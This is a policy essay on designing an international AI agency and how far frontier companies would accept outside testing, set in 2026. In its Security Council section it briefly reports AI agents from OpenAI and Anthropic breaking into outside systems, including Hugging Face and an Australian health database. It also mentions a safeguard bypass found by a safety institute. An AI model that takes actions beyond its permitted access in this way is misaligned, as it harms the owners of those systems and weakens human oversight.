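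ICANN gives companies the most power of the three. It is a private non-profit corporation that enforces its rules through contracts, so a company that breaks them can lose its right to sell domain names. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* uses it as one model for a body in which states, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. The body would keep a register of approved APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a company's model. A company that broke the rules would lose its registration or its access keys. States could veto the basic standards. Companies would help regulate access but could not define the risk categories on their own.

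ICANN's contracts have force because nearly everybody relies on one shared system of domain names. AI has no such system, so Bayer calls API control an "artificial bottleneck". But the frontier companies run their own APIs, so the agency could cut off access only if they had agreed to let it, or if governments outlawed unregistered interfaces. Bayer acknowledges that companies could use unregistered APIs or closed systems, and a model that a company uses only internally would not appear on the register. ICANN also has an easier job. Chesterman observes that its disputes concern only unique identifiers such as domain names, so they are few in kind and simple to define. By contrast, experts often disagree about whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

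### Capture, and who gets left out

The main objection to company seats is that they invite regulatory capture. Companies with seats could use their greater knowledge to influence the rules while the agency was still drafting them. A company could favour a test that its own models pass easily, or one too expensive for smaller rivals.

Critics cite the AI for Good Global Commission as an example. The ITU launched it in July 2026 under Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members, of whom 27 are company executives or investors, eight come from governments, six come from intergovernmental organisations, and three represent an industry association and two foundations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia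 have seats, but OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the American and Chinese governments do not.

Benioff told Axios (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026) that the commission's members would include people who "represent communities". But more than 45 organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists, complained in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) of an apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation. They reminded the ITU that it had spent two decades defending a model of internet governance that includes both groups. They wrote that international AI bodies too often invite civil society only to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities.

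The signatories asked for independent civil society and academic participation within the commission, a regular channel for outside expertise, and an explanation of how the commission relates to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. They called industry an indispensable participant and did not ask the ITU to remove any company. Their complaint is about who else takes part, and an agency could address it without taking seats from companies.

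Whom the agency hears from matters for safety as well as fairness. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people hear soonest from those AI affects. An agency that heard mainly from developers would learn a lot about training runs but might miss harm to children. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now said that attendees at the ITU's summit had spent the week hearing what the industry means by "good". If he is right, companies can shape an agenda well before any vote.

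The commission makes few decisions that companies could capture, though. AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* describes annual meetings and "clear calls to action", and the commission cannot make rules, so it is weak evidence that companies would capture a real regulator. It is better evidence about participation, since Anthropic and Google both accepted seats on a body their home government had not joined, but membership requires very little of them. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that Kagame said at the launch that success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors. If companies' cooperation is that important, they can use it to bargain.

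### A voice without a vote

Supporters of company seats can reply that the agency should let companies speak but not vote, adopt strict conflict-of-interest rules, and get its funding from sources other than the companies.

Giving companies a voice without a vote has ample precedent. They have that role in the ITU's study groups, industry observers have it in aviation, and Altman and Amodei have spoken to the Security Council. The arrangement stops companies from outvoting governments, but it does less to limit their influence on drafting, because specialists may settle the details of a standard long before states approve it. A delegate from a small country will struggle to notice that a threshold suits one company. The agency would need independent engineers in the drafting groups, and would probably have to pay for civil society groups to attend, since few can match a technology company's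 travel budget.

To prevent conflicts of interest, the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted to exclude industry-backed members from the UN's scientific panel but allow consultation with the private sector, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Bayer suggests rotating seats, open nominations, rights of appeal and public comment on important decisions. Strict exclusion is easier for a scientific panel than for an agency that has to test the newest models. If most new AI doctorates go to industry, banning everyone with industry backing would rule out many of the people who understand those models. A narrower rule would probably work better. For example, a Google engineer could help design a test but take no part in judging how Google's models performed on it.

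An agency could pay its ordinary costs without company money. States bear the ILO's expenses, and the ITU could lose every Sector Member's fee and keep more than 90 per cent of its planned revenue. But testing frontier models is expensive. The ITU's entire budget for 2026 is about 160 million francs, a small fraction of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2021. If companies donated the computing power for the tests, the agency would still depend on them, even with states paying every salary. To avoid that, states would have to buy the computing power or require companies by law to supply it.

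The reply therefore deals well with formal control but only partly with influence. Companies would have no votes and provide little of the funding, but they would still know more than anyone else involved, which is why the agency wanted them there. The safeguards also make a seat less attractive, because a company that cannot vote, judge its own models or buy influence gets only a hearing and early news of the rules. That may well be enough to get it to attend meetings and help with standards.

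To secure access as well, the agency could make testing a condition of a seat, so that any company helping to write a test would have to submit its own models to it. A company that disliked those terms could decline the seat, and the agency would then need a government to compel testing.

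## The view that a central agency is the wrong design

A government can compel a company to submit its models for testing. Critics of an IAEA for AI doubt that the American or Chinese government would do so for an international body, or that the companies would volunteer. They also think the nuclear comparison misleads people about what inspectors could find. They would rather strengthen existing institutions or create new arrangements that require fewer countries to agree.

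### How AI differs from nuclear technology

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the IAEA's safeguards depend on physical facts about nuclear weapons that have no equivalent in AI. They still call the safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are hard to make and leave such distinctive traces that inspectors can detect tiny amounts on a routine visit. AI is software, so anyone who has a copy of a model can make another without using up anything an inspector could count. AI also has uses throughout society, and companies increasingly design it for a mass market. Afina and Lewis conclude that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain,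 especially as open-source models spread.

The usual reply is to count chips and data centres, as Belfield and Trager and colleagues propose. Afina and Lewis themselves accept that training can require supercomputers. As a rough calculation, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, which is Belfield's threshold for regulation, would then take 30,000 chips a little over three months and 1,000 chips almost eight years. A developer could hide 1,000 chips fairly easily, but the model would be badly out of date before training finished.

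But counting chips is less informative than counting uranium, because the same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model one week and to run a bank's customer service the next. An inspector who counts chips learns what a company could do, but needs access to its systems to learn what it did. Counting is also of little use once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. It therefore seems good enough for an agency that oversees a few large developers before they release their models, but it fails for one that is supposed to contain AI the way the IAEA helps to contain plutonium.

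Afina and Lewis also argue that governments do not agree on the danger AI poses. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons for founding the IAEA. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They worried that talk of extinction was distracting from harm AI was already doing, particularly to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

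This part of the argument is weaker now than when it was made. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and at first gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Gadinis, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). In September the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for stronger controls on frontier AI. But there is still no agreement among those whose support an agency would most need. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the fear of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

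Some people who reject the nuclear model still want strict rules. Afina and Lewis suggest overseeing AI products somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, with staged launches, risk assessments and thorough audits. Internationally, they would prefer an agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, or an expansion of bodies such as the ITU. A company would mostly have to share information with the international body, while its national regulator would make the binding decisions.

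### Rival powers and weak institutions

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) make a more political case in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward*. They argue that AI is central to competition between states, that international institutions work badly, and that governments disagree about which problems to tackle first. They therefore recommend strengthening the existing "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions, and improving coordination among them.

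Each of these barriers would also affect the companies. A government that treats AI as a strategic asset is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors into its leading company's data centres. If governments cannot agree whether the agency should deal with extinction, surveillance or lost jobs, a company cannot tell what it would be agreeing to.

In response to the point about rivalry, Altman argues that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together, because the IAEA began its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, according to SiliconANGLE. The IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, and it later extended them to larger reactors. An AI agency could similarly begin with incident reports and take on inspections once governments trusted it.

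The nuclear precedent is less encouraging because the IAEA's safeguards, as Afina and Lewis note, are aimed at states without nuclear weapons. The superpowers had therefore agreed mainly to inspections of other countries. An AI agency would have to inspect companies in the United States and China, which is closer to asking the superpowers to open their own weapons laboratories. Starting with a narrow scope would help governments found the agency, but it would postpone the requests that companies are most likely to refuse.

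### A network of national institutes

The leaders who called for stronger controls in September wanted compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting, and they proposed exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, considers the testing essential but has doubts about the institution. He shares the worry that governments depend on the companies' knowledge, and would first build the ability to test frontier models in many countries, then connect the results.

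His precedent is the internet, which no single organisation runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate network addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Internet security developed similarly. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was fragmented. A coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority. More response teams formed for particular networks, industries and countries, and since 1990 a forum called FIRST has helped them exchange information.

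In Komaitis's plan, national AI institutes would do for models roughly what the response teams do for networks. If the British institute found a way around a new model's safeguards, it would tell the other institutes through a secure channel. An institute in Nairobi could then repeat the test in Swahili and look for problems in local public services that an evaluator in California would miss. Each government would decide for itself what to do about the findings.

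For this to work, the institutes would need common standards for testing, security and reporting, so that a result from London meant the same in Nairobi. They would also need accreditation to show that they could handle frontier systems safely, and controlled access to the models, which the companies would have to grant.

The network therefore depends on the third degree of buy-in, giving access, and companies already give some. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general way to defeat its safeguards, and published the result. In the spring of 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that companies grant such access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under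 non-disclosure agreements. A company that trusts the British institute may not want the institute to share its findings with 30 others.

The internet comparison is weakest on this point. A response team usually works for the network it protects, and a bank is glad to learn of a flaw in its software. An AI company is less likely to welcome a public institute finding a flaw in its model a week before launch. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this gives each company more power to refuse tests. Governments could remove that power by making tests compulsory, as he wants, but the network would then depend on the same national laws as the schemes for certifying countries.

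A network also depends on its members. Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, the American institute, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). If CAISI became weak, the other institutes could carry on, which is an advantage over a single agency, but they would find it harder to replace CAISI's legal and practical ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

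### Altman's American-led forum

Altman's alternative would be more clearly centred in Washington. He raised it in June 2026 at a lunch with G7 leaders in France, days after the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

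Altman set out the idea in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. Participants that followed its rules would get access to the technology. Altman thought it could also govern the AI companies and guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Reece (2026) quotes him as writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

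The incentive would work well on countries that want American models. They could lose access if they refused the standards, and Washington had just shown it could cut them off. OpenAI makes the models, so it doesn't need that access. Its reward would presumably be steadier permission to sell abroad and a single set of rules. At the same lunch, Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

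These are good commercial reasons to attend and to pledge, but much weaker reasons to obey an order to delay a profitable model, and Altman left open who would enforce such an order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which G20 leaders created in response to the financial crisis. That board makes recommendations, and national authorities decide whether to put them into law. A forum modeled on it would leave every binding decision to the companies' home governments.

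Brookings wants the standards to be enforceable, and wants governments and civil society to help write them. It cites as precedents for enforcement the Basel III international capital rules for banks, which national regulators enforced, and the FATF's blacklisting. It expects companies to prefer purely technical standards, which would let governments look active without changing how the companies behave.

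Lehane described the forum as a place for "democratic countries", so China, where DeepSeek is based, would probably stay outside. A smaller group should find it easier to agree. But countries that disliked the American terms could still use Chinese models, and losing access to American models would matter less as the Chinese ones improved.

### The companies' own standards authority

Other companies have proposed to regulate themselves. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members.

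Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. The companies would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process was shown to work, a frontier model from any country would have to pass before its release in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

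FINRA has authority because its powers support one another. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* says that the organization is not part of the government, gets most of its money from fees, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator. FINRA's *serving investors and members* (2024) adds that public governors, who cannot have material business ties to brokers, hold most of the seats on its board. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that ignores a fine risks expulsion, which would bar it from that business. A firm can appeal to the SEC if FINRA treats it unfairly.

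The White House considered a similar body for AI and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication The Information. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

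In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the three companies' plan for a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. The article lists four intended tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

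| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July 2026) | Standards Authority (plan of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, under federal law | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of release in the US | No law requires it, and the membership rules are undecided |
| Fines | Yes | None mentioned | None announced |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's right to trade for the public | None mentioned, but a model that failed could not enter the US market | None announced, and it would not stop a release |
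| Government supervision | Yes, by the SEC | Yes, by federal agencies | None |

Like FINRA, the planned Authority would write rules, but it would have none of the four features that make brokers obey FINRA's. FINRA's fines totaled $74.2 million in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The Authority could write fines into a contract with its members, but a company could resign if the penalties became too heavy. If the Authority told Google to hold back a new Gemini model for two months, Google could leave and release it anyway, though this would hurt its reputation somewhat. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan did not yet specify the Authority's enforcement powers.

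Other developers might never join. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in its first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Straits Times reports that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Antitrust law may also limit the ability of three competitors to agree on a slowdown or punish a rival.

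The lack of government supervision has some defenders. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A federal AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House, and he thinks the companies want rules but fear such a regulator. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the standards out of the president's control, but it doesn't justify leaving them to the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators who depend on industry money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which were paid by the firms whose debt they rated. It wants the writing of standards to be funded only by neutral sources, while companies help pay for shared testing equipment.

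Little seems to have become public about the Authority since September, but its founders have made a related promise. At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that Washington was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Meta and Nvidia signed even though Zuckerberg and Huang had resisted a regulator. The pledge could still help the Authority, since somebody will have to decide who is qualified to carry out the audits.

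### A first step or a substitute

The companies present self-regulation as a first step. Hassabis calls his American body "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules and must eventually extend across borders. An international agency could save years if it inherited working tests, trained auditors and an agreed form for reporting incidents. The two kinds of body can also coexist, as the IAEA and the nuclear industry's own peer-review organisations do.

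Accounting is the best precedent for this hope. Gadinis recounts that in 1973 professional bodies founded an international committee for accounting standards, which was a private club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

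The same history can support the opposite answer. The club took 28 years to produce an independent board, which remained a private body whose standards national regulators enforce, and no treaty agency followed. The United States kept its own standards instead of adopting the international ones. If AI followed the same path, the world might get respected audits and common reports, but no international inspectors and no international body that could delay a release.

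The Authority's origins also suggest that it could be a substitute for federal oversight. The companies wanted that oversight first and turned to a private body when they could not get it. Trump has since praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The same three companies had earlier helped found another industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. A government that dislikes regulation can point to such an organisation as proof that it need not act.

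Even a body acting in good faith would struggle to decide what to certify. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when and by whom. The Council on Foreign Relations says that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that a certificate soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing. The companies' engineers could do useful work on these problems whether or not an agency is ever created.

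The Authority would probably become a first step only if a government did what the SEC did to the accountants. A regulator with a large market could refuse to accept the Authority's certificates until independent people ran it and its rules covered every frontier developer. The American government has the most influence over the three founders but has so far settled for promises. The European Union could try instead, because the companies want to sell there, though the Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept any industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

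## What companies' attendance at international AI meetings shows

OpenAI and Google are helping to plan a private standards body for AI, but neither attended the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, held in Bangkok in June 2025. DeepSeek did not attend either. The companies' behaviour at other meetings gives some reason to doubt that they stayed away out of hostility to outside rules, so their absence may not mean that they would refuse to let inspectors into their data centres.

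### The Bangkok forum

The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, reports that the three-day forum drew more than 1,000 participants, including 35 government ministers, mainly from Asia-Pacific, Africa and Latin America. Neither the United States nor China sent a government delegation, although a Chinese academic, Zeng Yi, spoke on a panel.

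UNESCO paid for the newspaper's trip. This gives little reason to doubt that the world's largest AI companies were absent, because a sponsored reporter might be inclined to flatter the host, and their absence is unflattering. The article does not explain the absences or say whether UNESCO had invited the companies. It also names only three companies as absent, so it does not establish whether others, such as Anthropic, attended.

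A key aim of the forum was to discuss UNESCO's readiness assessment methodology, which helps governments turn the agency's ethics recommendations into policy. More than 70 countries have taken part in the assessment. Its questionnaire includes a question about whether the government has specifically considered AI's impact on land and water use, which a ministry official can answer but OpenAI can't. Irakli Khodeli, who heads the ethics work of UNESCO's AI unit, described the event as "a workshop for members to exchange notes", and UNESCO's members are states.

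UNESCO's director general, Audrey Azoulay, opened the forum by calling for governments, businesses and civil society to work together. The companies also had commercial reasons to come. Thailand's prime minister presented plans in her speech for 90,000 AI professionals and more than $15 billion in AI infrastructure spending. But a company can pursue such business in private meetings with the Thai government, without attending a workshop on ethics.

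Nobody at the forum in Bangkok was asking companies to submit to inspection. Zeng said that countries could easily agree on words such as transparency but found it much harder to turn them into concrete measures, which an IAEA-style agency would have to do.

### Eight meetings compared

The table compares the Bangkok meeting with seven others, four of which belong to the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Where attendance is marked "Unknown," companies may still have attended.

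| Meeting | Powers over companies | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | DeepSeek | Major governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | None | All three, through chief executives (Google through the head of Google DeepMind) | Unknown | US, China, Britain |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | None | All three made commitments there; rank of delegates unknown | Unknown | US, Britain; China not at the leaders' session |
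| Paris summit, February 2025 | None | All three, through chief executives | Unknown | US, China, France, India |
| UNESCO forum, Bangkok, June 2025 | None; UNESCO makes recommendations to states | OpenAI and Google absent; Anthropic unknown | Absent | Neither the US nor China |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | None | All three, through chief executives | Unknown | US, India; China unknown |
| G7, Évian, June 2026 | None of its own, though its members can pass laws | OpenAI and Anthropic, through chief executives; Google unknown | Unknown | The G7 countries, including the US; China is not a member |
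| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | None; a forum for discussion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; every country could attend |
| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Can bind states, but this was a briefing | OpenAI and Anthropic, through chief executives; Google not among the speakers | Apparently did not speak | US, China, Russia, Britain, France |

Five of the eight meetings drew the chief executive of at least one frontier company. Chief executives have little time, so their frequent attendance suggests that their companies have some interest in international discussion of AI. Bangkok is the only meeting OpenAI is known to have missed. That absence is weak evidence that OpenAI avoids multilateral forums in general, but better evidence that it skips some UN meetings.

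The Global Dialogue in Geneva would be the most useful comparison because, like the Bangkok meeting, it was open to countries at every level of development and dealt with poorer countries' capacity to use and govern AI. It is also the UN's standing forum on AI, so governments might well discuss a proposed agency there. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the event's website, listed Guterres, the president of the General Assembly and the prime minister of Luxembourg among the guests. It also advertised "AI leaders from the private sector" but did not name them on its front page.

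If OpenAI and Google sent senior people to Geneva, Bangkok starts to look like an exception. If they sent nobody, they may tend to avoid the UN's universal meetings in favour of smaller ones with more powerful guests. Anthropic and Google accepted seats on the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission that month, which is weak evidence against such a pattern.

### The Security Council session

The best-documented of these meetings is the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France convened while it held the Council's presidency. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The meeting took place in the same week as the General Assembly's annual debate, where 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according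 to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

The companies also had incidents to explain. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's timeline of the July break-in, which lists about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outsiders' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Companies in this position have a strong reason to appear before the Council, regardless of their views on inspectors.

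Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. He said that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. He called for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Stanciuc also quotes him as saying that the companies can slow down, contrary to their claim that they would if competition allowed it.

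Speaking in the chamber, Altman denied being locked in a race and said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, ABC News reports. He and Bengio therefore agreed that a company could slow down alone, but differed on whether outsiders should have to trust it to do so.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the executives asked for. Altman said that companies should not build a system unless they could provide strong evidence that people could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and a system for classifying and reporting incidents.

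Under Altman's proposals, the company would produce the evidence and governments would compare it against a shared standard. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must help shape them. He clearly accepted outside authority in principle, but left open whether a government could examine the company's systems itself or would have to rely on what the company chose to submit.

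Amodei, who appeared by video, made three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments;
- global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

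The second is the closest any of the executives came to the work of the IAEA. Amodei would have states do the verifying, and Xinhua's account does not report him asking for a new agency. It is also unclear whose commitments the states would verify. Even if only governments made commitments, somebody would have to examine the companies' models to find out whether a government had kept its word.

Amodei had been more specific about access eleven days earlier. In an essay of 12 September he suggested that independent evaluators should have continuous access to frontier companies, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* (2026). An evaluator with continuous access could follow a model through training instead of seeing it for a few weeks before release. This is a considerable concession, but "independent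 evaluators" could mean a firm that the company hires, a national institute or an international inspectorate. A company might welcome one and refuse another.

The third executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, also spoke by video. His company had been the victim of the July attack. He suggested a different kind of check, the mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that people outside the company could study an incident and defend themselves. He also called for more use of open-source AI. He sees the greatest danger as an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

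Delangue's proposal would spread verification among many researchers instead of reserving it for officials. It suits the business of a model-sharing platform, and the duty to publish traces would fall most heavily on companies that run powerful agents. An agency could still use the idea. If the law required companies to give inspectors full traces, the inspectors would depend much less on a company's own summary of what had gone wrong.

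No Chinese company seems to have spoken. The day before the session, Stanciuc's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would join the briefing. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was reportedly also invited to make a statement. But that same day a French official listed only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, names the same four as the invited speakers.

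The companies may have declined, Beijing may have preferred to speak for them, or the organisers may have changed the programme, but there is no direct evidence for any of these explanations. China's ambassador did address the meeting. Nine days earlier, China's foreign ministry had responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", so DeepSeek might reasonably have hesitated to share a platform with Amodei.

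The governments disagreed about what should follow. France's foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative thought each state should decide on its own controls and the dialogue should be intergovernmental, which would presumably leave companies with little part in it. The executives had come to a body that can bind states, but that day it was asking for their views, and its members were far from agreeing on anything to enforce.

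### Why a company might stay away

UNESCO's lack of power over companies may have made its Bangkok meeting easier to skip, but it does not by itself explain their absence. Chief executives attended the summits at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi, which had no such power either. They also went to the Security Council, which has more legal authority than any other body in the table.

It is harder to rule out that nobody invited the companies. Executives need an invitation to address the Security Council, so Google's absence from the list of speakers is not evidence of its attitude. The hosts of the AI summits also chose their guests. UNESCO clearly wanted businesses to be involved, and several other companies had signed a UNESCO pledge in 2024, but that does not establish that OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek were invited to Bangkok. Until someone publishes the invitation list, it is safer to say that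 they were absent than that they boycotted the meeting.

The agenda probably affected attendance. Bangkok was largely about helping governments, many from poorer countries, prepare for AI. Khodeli said that some countries put security first while others mainly wanted access to the technology. A company whose staff work on frontier safety would have found fewer sessions to contribute to than at Bletchley. But the needs of poorer countries do not by themselves keep companies away, since the chief executives went to Delhi. India also offered them an enormous market and a meeting with its prime minister, which a workshop on a government questionnaire did not.

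Of the five explanations, the behaviour of the home governments fits the table best, at least for the American companies. Wherever the attendance of both is known, OpenAI attended when the American government did and stayed away when it did not. American companies seem to attend when Washington does, whether or not it supports the meeting's purpose or result. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios told a Security Council debate in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Altman and Amodei still addressed the Council a year later, a day after President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI in a speech to the UN.

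This explanation has exceptions. Anthropic and Google joined the AI for Good Global Commission although the American government had no seat on it, so they evidently do not need their government to take part. DeepSeek fits even less well, since China spoke at the Security Council and DeepSeek apparently did not. The companies may not be following their governments at all. Foreign ministers and chief executives both receive too many invitations and tend to choose meetings that other powerful people will attend, so each could have seen the Bangkok programme and decided independently to skip it.

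The table gives little support to the remaining explanation, that the companies reject outside rules, which would have the worst implications for an agency. OpenAI missed Bangkok, but its founders had asked two years earlier for an international authority with powers of inspection. Meta sent its chief AI officer to Delhi, but its chief executive later opposed an American regulator. In neither case did attendance match willingness to accept rules. OpenAI could have been insincere in 2023, and its more recent proposals are milder, but its absence from a workshop on government questionnaires does not show that it was insincere.

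The table therefore suggests that companies stay away because of some mixture of absent home governments and an agenda that offers them little. It cannot separate the two, because Bangkok is the only meeting the companies are confirmed to have missed, and it had both features. A forum on frontier safety that the United States boycotted would be a much better test, as would a UNESCO workshop with a large American delegation.

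### How little attendance says about inspection

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a rough size on the evidence. Suppose that, before looking at any meetings, an observer thinks a company is equally likely to accept or refuse international inspection. After seeing the company do something, the observer should divide the chance that a willing company would do it by the sum of the chances for a willing and an unwilling company:

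P(accepts | action) = a / (a + r)

Here a is the chance that a company willing to accept inspection would act this way, and r is the same chance for a company that would refuse inspection. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| What the company does | a | r | Chance that it accepts inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a forum like Bangkok | 85% | 95% | 47% |
| Sends its chief executive to the Security Council | 90% | 80% | 53% |
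| Lets an international team test an unreleased model | 60% | 15% | 80% |

Skipping the forum lowers the estimate from 50 to 47 per cent, and the speech in New York raises it by the same amount. Changes this small are hardly worth reporting. Letting in an international team raises the estimate a great deal, because a company that opposed inspection would rarely agree to that.

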